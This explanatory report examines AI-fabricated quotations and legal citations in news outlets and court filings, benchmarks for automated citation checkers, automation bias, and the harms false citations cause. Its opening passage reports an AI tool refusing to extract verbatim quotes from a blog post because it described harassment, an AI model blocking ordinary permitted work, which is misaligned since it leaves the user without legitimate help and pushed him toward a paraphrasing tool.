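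Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. Edwards, who was ill with a fever, tried to use an experimental tool to extract verbatim quotations from Shambaugh's own blog. The tool refused, apparently because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He put it in his notes as a quotation without checking it against the blog, he explained in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

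A writer can easily take this route by accident. While working on the same text for the same article, Edwards switched from a tool meant for copying to one that rewrites, and his notes did not mark the change. Ars Technica published the story on 13 February and took it down two days later, after Shambaugh objected. Techdirt quotes his further complaint that several news outlets had spoken to him about the incident, but Ars Technica had not contacted him. A call to him might have exposed the false quotations before publication. After reviewing recent work, Ars Technica called it an isolated incident in its *Editor’s Note* (2026), and later dismissed Edwards.

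Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, part of the company that owns NRC. He wrote a blog about journalism, working from AI summaries of reports. Menno van den Bos, writing for NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts. Stephens (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes* that seven of the people quoted denied making the statements. Vandermeersch had noticed false quotations in two posts late in 2025 but had not corrected them.

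He explained that he had trusted the summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrase. That explanation doesn't fit one of his posts well, though it may be true of others. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he misquoted, describes his post about a special issue on the future of journalism. He quoted eight commentators, none of whom appeared in the issue as he described. The writer searched for the remark attributed to her and could not find it. There seems to have been no original to paraphrase, so calling the words paraphrases would not have made them accurate.

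A similar failure occurred at the Danish newspaper Berlingske in May 2026, when a journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles. Berlingske found that the tool had never received the article and had made up quotations and experts. The paper cut seven paragraphs, corrected two more quotations and suspended the journalist. Models often make up content when a source is missing, as the retrieval tests described earlier also showed.

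All four writers could have checked the original, and Edwards needed only to search the text of a web page he had already opened. Van den Bos, the Times reader and Shambaugh were all outside the publications in which they found false quotations. Berlingske's rules allowed staff to use AI for research and summaries but not to produce articles directly, a distinction that is hard to maintain once a summary contains sentences in quotation marks.

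### A summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included several books that did not exist. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. The list also attributed invented titles to the real novelists Brit Bennett, Min Jin Lee, Rebecca Makkai and Taylor Jenkins Reid. According to George Washington University, the material also included quotations from experts whom nobody could identify. At least three people or organisations handled the copy before publication.

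Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, produced the summer reading list insert. He admitted using AI, including ChatGPT and Claude, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*. He called his mistake "a really bad error on my part". The missing check was to look up each title in a library or bookshop catalogue. Every large catalogue would list a novel by Isabel Allende, so failing to find one there would have been much stronger evidence of fabrication than a failed search for an obscure court order.

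King Features, a syndicator owned by the publisher Hearst, sold the supplement to newspapers. It told the Sun-Times that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, and that the freelancer had not disclosed his use of it. To catch a writer who ignored the policy, someone at King Features would have had to check the finished copy. Looking up a few of the books would have shown that some were invented, whether by a model or a person.

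The Sun-Times then published the section "without review from our editorial team". A books editor might have recognised that Allende had no such novel. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a breach of the paper's policies and promised better vetting of supplements. Syndicated sections are cheaper partly because each newspaper doesn't have to produce its own. Checking every item again would remove some of that saving, but someone in the chain has to check each item once.

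Finally, the Sun-Times did not tell readers that the section came from another company, so they had good reason to assume that the paper's own staff had chosen the books. A label would not have corrected any titles, but readers would have known whose checking they were relying on.

Three stages protect readers only if people at each stage do their own checking, as with a second review at a law firm. King Features relied on the freelancer to follow its policy, and the Sun-Times relied on King Features, so it appears that no one looked up the books in a catalogue. Syndication also spreads one writer's error more widely. King Features sold the supplement to a "handful" of publications, according to Tobitt. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the company dismissed Buscaglia, though this removes only one of the weak points.

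Four months earlier, the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had made a similar error in a list of the five best Dutch books of 2024. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who had written one of them, noticed that the magazine described his plot wrongly. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got much the same description. Because the books were real, a catalogue search would have found nothing wrong with the list, and only someone who had read them would have found the mistakes.

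### Invented authors

In May 2025 Wired published a story by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard and took it down soon afterwards. Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, alerted Press Gazette to a suspicious pitch from her. After Press Gazette began investigating, Business Insider and several other publications removed her articles in August. Most of her stories relied on named people who could not be traced. Wired concluded that its article was an AI fabrication. It admitted that the story had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays because of doubts about their authors or accuracy.

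The impostor who fooled Science used the name of Caroline Williams, a real British science journalist. Someone using her name also pitched to Nature, Undark and other publications. Science's news editors dealt with the impostor only by email, put the draft through several rounds of revision, and published it as a story about how heartbeats affect the brain. Three months later they saw the real Williams warning other editors, and they removed the story in September 2026. They wrote in their note that they had so far identified no specific errors. They had found two of the story's quotations in earlier stories by other writers.

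These details make the Science story weak evidence about hallucination. Two of the quotations were stolen from other people's published work, not invented. The writer probably used AI, but deceived Science by pretending to be someone else. A more accurate model would have made the article harder to detect because it would have left fewer errors to notice. The same applies to Blanchard's stories.

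Such impostors often gain trust from earlier publications. Canadian outlets published Daniel Robson, apparently also an invented writer, more than two dozen times. Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of Policy Options, accepted an article partly because other Canadian publications had already printed Robson's work, and called this a "trust cascade". The Florida weekly Port St Joe Star ran a column by another invented author because it came through a small think tank that regularly sent the paper material. The column was part of an operation run from Iran. OpenAI found that the operation had placed almost 100 articles under seven false names at around a dozen outlets. Its operators used ChatGPT to review and refine their articles, so the arguments may well have been their own.

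Wired and the Mississippi Free Press both became suspicious when the author asked for payment. In the Mississippi case, the name on the invoice did not match the byline, though the column had seemed ordinary to the editor. Routine administrative checks may therefore detect impostors better than careful reading does, at least now that models write competent columns.

### Undisclosed use without a known error

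In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to an opinion article by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. He had used AI to condense a longer draft, which broke the paper's code of conduct. The note does not cite factual error as a reason. Within two weeks the Wall Street Journal faced the same complaint about an article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who told a reporter, "of course I used AI". The Journal defended the article. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument, and nobody doubted that this one did.

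The two papers disagree mainly about authorship, not accuracy. The German Press Council, which handles complaints against newspapers, is closer to Gigot's position. It considers labels on AI-written text unnecessary because newsrooms are fully responsible for what they publish, however they produce it. The media researcher Vera Katzenberger objects that people buy a newspaper partly for the judgement of particular writers, and may feel deceived if a model has written the opinion. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports both views and describes how, in June, Tagesspiegel took down several columns by its former editor-in-chief. Katzenberger's objection seems right for someone who lets a model form the argument, but it is less convincing for Hausmann if the model only shortened what he had written.

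The Washington Sun, an American news outlet, removed some stories and revised others in December 2026 because they broke its ban on AI in writing and editing. Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026) quotes the outlet on the policy breach but mentions no false claim. Counting such cases as hallucinations would make models look less accurate than the evidence supports.

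Undisclosed AI use can make errors more likely to be published, because an editor who doesn't know that a model helped has less reason to check for invented titles or quotations. AI can also introduce problems that the writer doesn't notice. A freelance critic for the New York Times used AI on a draft book review, and the tool added language from a Guardian review of the same novel. The added language wasn't false, but a reader recognised it and the Times ended its relationship with the critic.

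### How much newspaper text is AI-written

Little of the AI writing in newspapers becomes a scandal. Researchers at the University of Maryland tried to measure how much newspapers publish in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). They ran recent articles from American newspapers through Pangram, the commercial detector that Shah and Levy also used on court filings. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found public AI policies at only 12 of the newspapers.

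False alarms probably explain little of the 9.1% of articles that the audit flagged. Pangram's developers report that it wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news text, and a separate evaluation found a false positive rate of 0.08%. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 human-written articles would produce eight false alarms, while the audit flagged 910 in every 10,000. Pangram has also been tested more thoroughly on news than on legal writing. The true share could be higher than 9.1%, since a detector may miss AI-written passages that someone has thoroughly rewritten.

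The detector may flag an article as AI-generated whether a model condensed a reporter's draft, translated a press release or invented a town meeting. The 9.1% is therefore the share of articles in which a model had a chance to introduce an error.

The share of news that is AI-written has probably risen since 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that just under a quarter of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Web pages include shops and spam as well as journalism, so newspapers may not have followed the same trend. Little data exists for most countries. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), which presents a detector for Turkish news, reports that nobody had previously measured the rate there.

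### Why a list of scandals gives no error rate

Press Gazette's list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it gives neither the total number of articles with errors nor the number that people checked. Tobitt describes it as a round-up of the "main" cases and asks readers to email any that are missing. A minor mistake in a small local paper is much less likely to be listed than one at the New York Times or one by a reporter who covers AI.

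A rough calculation suggests how much the list could be missing. A newspaper that publishes 50 articles a day, 9.1% of them with some AI text, would publish about 1,660 such articles a year. If 1% of those contained a false statement generated by AI, the newspaper would produce about 17 cases a year. The list has eight entries of that kind for the whole world in nearly four years. Either far fewer than 1% of such articles contain these errors, or almost all of the errors go unnoticed or are left off the list. The second explanation is more plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the list alone.

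The number of entries is also a poor measure of growth. Tobitt's April 2026 version had 12 entries, so the list nearly tripled in six months, but six of the 21 additions were incidents from March 2026 or earlier that the April version had left out, including Politiken's fact box and the Ars Technica story. An entry may cover anything from a single paragraph to almost 100 articles. Blanchard's stories and the Business Insider essays have separate entries, although one investigation led to the other.

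Press Gazette also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026 it launched Made by Humans, a tool meant to stop publishers from printing misleading AI content (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). This interest might affect which incidents Press Gazette looks for, and Waugh's article on Quartz cites a result from the tool. It is no reason to doubt the individual entries, most of which quote a correction or statement from the outlet involved.

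Two of the cases provide a rate because someone checked a whole set of articles. CNET corrected 41 of 77 stories, and van den Bos found unverifiable quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts. Both checks began after someone had found a problem, so the rates are likely to be higher than usual. CNET's tool also predates nearly all current models.

Ordinary journalism contains plenty of errors too. Cyca recalls that the New York Times has called Vancouver Island "Victoria Island" at least three times, and that an article she edited gave the wrong size for a protected area because the official press release was wrong. A fair comparison would apply the same audit to human and AI-assisted stories on similar subjects. CNET audited only the AI-assisted 1% of its output, so there is no human rate to compare with the 53%. If the same editors had found something to correct in 40% of human-written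 explainers, the tool would look only slightly worse than the staff, but if they had found 5%, it would look much worse.

Cyca argues that printing an AI-generated quotation is a different category of error from mishearing someone, and that newsrooms should treat it as seriously as other fabrication. She compares it to the cases of Jayson Blair, who left the Times in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting, and Stephen Glass, who did the same at The New Republic in the 1990s. The result is much the same for readers, since the quoted words were never spoken. But Blair and Glass knew they were inventing things, while the Times bureau chief appears to have believed a false transcript that she should have checked. Such careless errors could still become more common than deliberate fabrication ever was, because pasting a model's answer into a story takes no dishonesty.

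## What checking catches and what it misses

Anyone who can open the cited decision can catch all five kinds of citation error. The check has five steps, and each one catches a different kind.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Look up the volume, series and page | A case that does not exist |
| Compare the name found there with the name in the brief | A case name mismatch |
| Turn to the cited page | An incorrect pincite |
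| Search the decision for the quoted words | A misquotation |
| Read the decision and ask whether it supports the claim | A misrepresented case |

The first two steps usually take a minute or so and need no legal training. The fourth is a text search. The last takes longest because the checker has to understand what the court decided and notice, for instance, whether a passage comes from the majority or a dissenting judge. None of the steps shows whether a later court overturned the decision. Lawyers check that in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case.

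Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, found errors of the last two kinds in a motion that a man without a lawyer had filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The motion concerned discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. It attributed a sentence to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* that is not in that decision. It also cited *Terramar Retail Centers v. Marion #2-Seaport Trust*, a real case that did not involve discovery, on a court's discretion in discovery disputes.

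### A correction that removed the quotation marks

Nine months later the same judge received a brief with similar problems from a law firm, in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. According to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed the brief on January 22, 2026, and on January 27 the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief, which kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

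For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for a principle about fiduciaries, people such as company directors who must act in someone else's interest. The brief claimed that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries' personal finances nearly always align with those of the companies they serve. *Perconti* contains no such principle and concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

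This made the brief harder to check. Anyone could have exposed the first version by searching *Perconti* for the quoted words. Without quotation marks, a checker had no exact words to search for and had to read the decision. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Looking up the authorities can confirm only that they are real. In July, Will ordered the lawyer to explain whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before he filed the correction.

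The lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking them after the review. The false statements reached the court even though the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

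Review by senior people can fail in the same way. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a brief with 58 citations, one of them fake. The partner who drafted it had used ChatGPT, and she knew other partners would review her work. They did, but they missed the fake citation. Lead counsel later argued that it was just one citation of 58. That is fair, but a single fake among that many is also easy for a spot check to miss.

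### Why people accept fluent answers

Automation bias is psychologists' term for giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The finding about effort fits legal drafting fairly well, because leaving a false citation in a draft takes no work, while correcting it may mean finding another case, or dropping the argument if there isn't one.

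Medical researchers studied automation bias well before ChatGPT. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of studies in which doctors and other clinicians used computer advice for tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. Wrong advice increased the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice. The meta-analysis drew on few studies, and none of them tested software that produced fluent paragraphs.

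Fluency probably makes the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's advice seems more credible because it comes with a natural-language explanation. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Teams with explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

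*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact page of a decision should therefore help a lawyer more than another paragraph of reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't generally trust machines too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation 143 times (9.0%) in one group and 20 times (3.9%) in the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

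The order of events may explain much of the difference. These participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, a procedure that *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate view. To form one when checking a citation, the lawyer could read the decision and summarize it in one written sentence before looking at what the brief says about it.

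### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, was published in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recalls that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders questioned his citations. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Another quotation attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher something she had never said.

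Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. People caught the errors with visible faults, such as dead links, false document numbers or quotations with no source. "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived," he writes. Careful editing finds sentences that look wrong, so it can miss a plausible remark attributed to a well-known journalist. A sixth round would have caught the Swisher quotation only if someone had looked for the original or asked her, which Rosenbaum did for the new edition.

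He also writes that AI altered some of the quotations during the 15 months of editing. This defence puts some of the blame on the software, though he accepts responsibility for the errors. If he is right, even a perfect check of the first draft would not have caught those changes. Quotations therefore need checking against their sources after the last edit, especially if a model has edited the text since the previous check.

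### LePhantomCite

Checking citations is repetitive, so it is natural to give the job to a computer. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well models do this. It contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 (24.6%) have an error.

The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of those excerpts. They replaced a reference with one to a series of law reports that does not exist, or swapped in the name or reference of another real case. For wrong pincites, they chose an earlier page of the same decision. For misquotations, they replaced a word or two with synonyms, and for misrepresentations, they had a model rewrite the brief's account of what the case held. The other 300 excerpts are the model-written summaries of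 real cases from Dahl's study, which the researchers had checked in Westlaw.

Five models worked as agents, taking a series of actions with tools. Each agent first listed every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt. It could then take up to 30 actions, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, searching the web, or searching the text of a decision. After each action it updated the list, marking each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Opus 4.8 with its own control software and similar search tools.

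The results below come from 390 excerpts the researchers set aside for testing. Precision is the share of a checker's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the real errors it finds.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B as an agent | 28.9% | 65.0% |
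| GPT-OSS 120B as an agent | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-8B as an agent | 12.0% | 41.1% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms. Search tools increased its recall by 26 percentage points, so looking things up accounted for much of the benefit. The kind of error mattered at least as much as the choice of checker.

| Kind of error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
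|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases warrants some caution because the inserted references use series that no publisher has ever printed, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The fake *Varghese* citation was much more convincing because it used a real series and volume. But GPT-5 would probably have caught *Varghese* too, since it also found every name mismatch, which required it to detect that a valid reference led to another case.

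Wrong pincites were the hardest errors to find, mostly because free copies of decisions often lack the printed page numbers. Of the decisions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Missed pincite errors also account for a good part of Claude Code's low recall. The reported rates imply that Claude Code found about 74% of the other errors and GPT-5 about 91%.

GPT-5 ran out of its 30 actions in 36.7% of the cases it missed, and that caused the miss. Another 30.6% of misses came from unreliability, such as stopping before it had checked everything on its list. More actions would help with short excerpts, but half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations, and agents that lose track of a few paragraphs will probably do worse on it.

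Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. It found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had made years before, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a reference to volume 587 of a series instead of 567. The researchers corrected the answer key. A misspelling like "Plyer" would not get a lawyer sanctioned, but a checker that finds such mistakes is useful even for a brief written without AI.

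### Whether the decision supports the claim

LePhantomCite mixes two tasks, finding a decision and understanding it. Demir and Canbaz tested understanding alone by giving seven models the full decision and one claim about it. The models had to label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. All seven did better with claims the decision contradicts than with claims it never addresses. Across the models, 4.3% of contradicted claims and 15.4% of unaddressed ones passed as supported. The false *Perconti* principle is in the harder group, because the decision deals with something else and doesn't contradict it.

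In one example, a claim describes an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gives only a section number of New York's traffic law. Models often marked the claim as supported, relying on what they had learned in training about that section. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, since the words are not in the decision. A judge would be unlikely to object to this claim, but a checker that fills gaps from training may also approve a generally true statement that the court never made.

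Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote might not be enough, since at least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims. The vote could therefore fail on up to 4.7% of claims, while the best model alone failed on about 3%.

### When errors are rarer

LePhantomCite's precision figures would be lower in most real documents. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong. Where errors are rarer, a checker has fewer chances to be right and more chances to raise a false alarm. If π is the share of citations that are wrong, R is recall, and f is the share of sound citations that the checker flags by mistake, then

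precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

The benchmark results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flags about 40% of sound citations and Claude Code about 6.4%. If 6.57% of citations were wrong, the rate at which GPT-5.1 produced false ones in the drafting experiment, a set of 1,000 would contain about 66 wrong citations and 934 sound ones. GPT-5 would flag 55 of the wrong ones and 373 of the sound ones, so about 13% of its flags would be correct. Claude Code would flag 41 of the wrong ones and 60 of the sound ones, so about 41% of its flags would be correct.

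| Share of citations that are wrong | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code precision |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's drafts) | 13% | 41% |
| 1.23% (the best GPT-4o's drafts) | 3% | 11% |

This calculation is rough. It treats each flagged passage as one independent citation, but in the benchmark a flagged passage can be a reference, a quotation or a legal claim, so one citation may set off several alarms. The 6.57% also covers only nonexistent and mismatched cases, which the checkers find more easily than other errors. With the recall rates for those two kinds alone, precision would be about 15% for GPT-5 and 49% for Claude Code, so most alarms would still be false.

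A checker with low precision can still save work. In a brief with 30 citations, about two of them false, GPT-5 would flag about 13. A lawyer who opened those 13 cases would find 1.7 of the false ones on average. Claude Code would flag about three, and opening them would reveal 1.2. Eleven needless lookups are a small burden for someone about to sign the brief. A court clerk or an opponent who is about to accuse somebody of inventing cases has more reason to want high precision. In either case, some errors remain among the citations the checker passed, and automation bias makes people least likely to look there, so the lawyer who signs still has to open all 30.

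### Real cases that free databases lack

Some false alarms come from sound citations that the checker cannot find. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from the appeal briefs, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these were Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers, which commercial publishers assign. A program that treated every missing citation as fake would flag about 95 of the 934 sound citations in the example above, which is more than the 66 false citations in that example.

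The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that are missing from CourtListener. Claude Code flagged about 11% of them and GPT-5 about a quarter, while the worst checker flagged 65.9%. The better checkers also searched elsewhere. When CourtListener had no record of "1996 WL 451054", GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document in a University of Michigan archive with that number and the right party's name.

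Another citation took much more effort to check. GPT-5 searched for *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* by name several times, looked up its Westlaw number three times, and tried the court's file number. It finally found a copy on a government website by searching the web for the words that the brief attributed to the decision. The copy confirmed the case, the date and the substance of the claim, but it did not show Westlaw's page numbers, so GPT-5 could not verify the specific page the brief cited.

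Court decisions are in the public domain in the United States, but no single free service has them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Large firms can afford these fees more easily than people suing without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues argue that if using AI responsibly comes to require access to a commercial database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky for those people.

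The first steps of the check are much easier in Canada than in the United States, where judges can't assume that a simple search will show whether a case exists. CanLII, a nonprofit that the Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal wrote in a 2025 decision that verifying whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

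Better coverage also makes a failed search more informative. If a database lacked only 1% of real cases (an illustrative figure) instead of 10%, searches for the same 1,000 citations would fail for about nine sound ones and the 66 false ones. Nearly nine in ten failed searches would then involve a false citation.

### Free checking tools

The Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offers several free tools for Americans. Its Citation Lookup takes a reference and opens the case, if CourtListener has it. Hicks explains on the organisation's website that the tool checks one citation at a time, so if a user pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first. Software developers can use a related service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. The organisation also offers a connector that lets several popular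 AI assistants search its records, which should prevent some false citations.

A person without a subscription can therefore do most of the manual check for any decision that CourtListener has in full. They can use the lookup to confirm the case and its name, then search the text for quotations and read it carefully. They may not be able to confirm the page number, and there is still no reliable free way to learn whether a later court has set the decision aside. The Free Law Project is building a free citator for that purpose and is testing it on a collection of good and bad law that it built with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

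Some bad legal work contains no citation errors. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking against a database can't catch those mistakes, and a client without a lawyer may never learn of them.

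## Who is harmed

The harm from a false citation depends largely on who finds it and when. A lawyer who finds one in a draft loses a few minutes. If an opponent finds it in a filed brief, both sides and the court spend time on it. A judge who copies it into a ruling may decide someone's case on law that doesn't exist.

### Clients

Some clients lose very little. AFP describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion to exclude evidence. He fined the lawyer but granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win after such errors "because they were right on the merits".

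Other clients lose the case or their lawyer. A federal judge in New York imposed "case-terminating sanctions" over AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. With such a sanction, the court usually dismisses the client's claim or gives judgment to the other side. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. In England, clients of the law firm Pinsent Masons had to move their case to new lawyers after a junior associate accepted an invented quotation from a statute, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026).

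Immigration clients probably have more to lose than most clients. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that two lawyers admitted they had not checked citations from unlicensed brief writers in a case about relief from deportation. A later correction may do little to help a client who has already left the country.

It is hard to tell how many clients lost because of the false citations. Mata's claim was filed too late, so it would have failed whatever his lawyers cited. In the Nebraska criminal appeal, the court removed the arguments that depended on two nonexistent cases, but those arguments may have been weak anyway.

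### Opponents and courts

Orders to repay opponents show roughly what it costs to establish that a case doesn't exist. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government. The New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000, after giving the opposing lawyers what the judge called the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In Massachusetts, the limit on repayment was $10,000.

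These awards come from serious disputes and probably include the cost of arguing about sanctions, so a typical false citation must cost much less. But if the judge orders no repayment, the opposing lawyer's client usually pays. The client may also recover nothing if the order is against a self-represented litigant with little money.

Judges complain mostly about lost time. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, handled a brief that cited only one real case, which the opponent had supplied. She wrote that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding AI errors or following the growing case law about them. In New York, magistrate judge Lee Dunst had to study lawyers' misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

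The total extra court time is probably modest. If each of the 2,334 decisions on Charlotin's list in late November took a court 20 extra hours (a guess), that would be about 47,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work for one person. Courts in at least 35 countries would have shared that work over more than three years.

Courts could lose more time if judges stopped trusting lawyers in general. The Supreme Court of India observed that judges now implicitly trust the precedents lawyers cite, and asked readers to imagine the hardship of verifying each one. American federal trial courts receive around 300,000 civil cases a year, including those brought by prisoners. If each case contained 20 citations and a clerk spent one minute confirming that each citation existed, the checks would take 100,000 hours a year.

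### False law in rulings

A fabricated citation does the most serious legal harm when it gets into a ruling, because the state enforces rulings. A losing party who discovers the error usually has to pay for an appeal to undo it.

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder, false imprisonment and a firearm offence. When Payne asked for a new trial, assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI to draft the state's opposition and a proposed order for the judge. The judge denied the request in September 2025 in an order that Leslie had largely prepared, so her unchecked citations became part of the court's reasoning.

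The state's highest court found the errors. Law&Crime reports that at oral argument, Chief Justice Nels Peterson counted at least five nonexistent cases in the order and five more that didn't support the points they were cited for. Leslie at first said she did not believe her version had contained those citations. After the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI and identified twelve more bad authorities in her trial briefs.

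On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The justices wrote that the misconduct had "sidetracked" them from deciding Payne's appeal. Their ruling removed the false law, but almost eight months after the original order, Payne still had no valid answer to her request.

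In Quebec, a residential care centre claimed about C$1.225 million from a health authority for a period when it had places available but received no payment. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, rejected the claim in August 2025 because the centre had missed a 90-day limit for giving notice. The centre and its association then looked up the five authorities he had used in his own reasoning. His references to three court decisions led to unrelated cases, the legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that an arbitration award he cited did not exist, and nobody could find the article he quoted.

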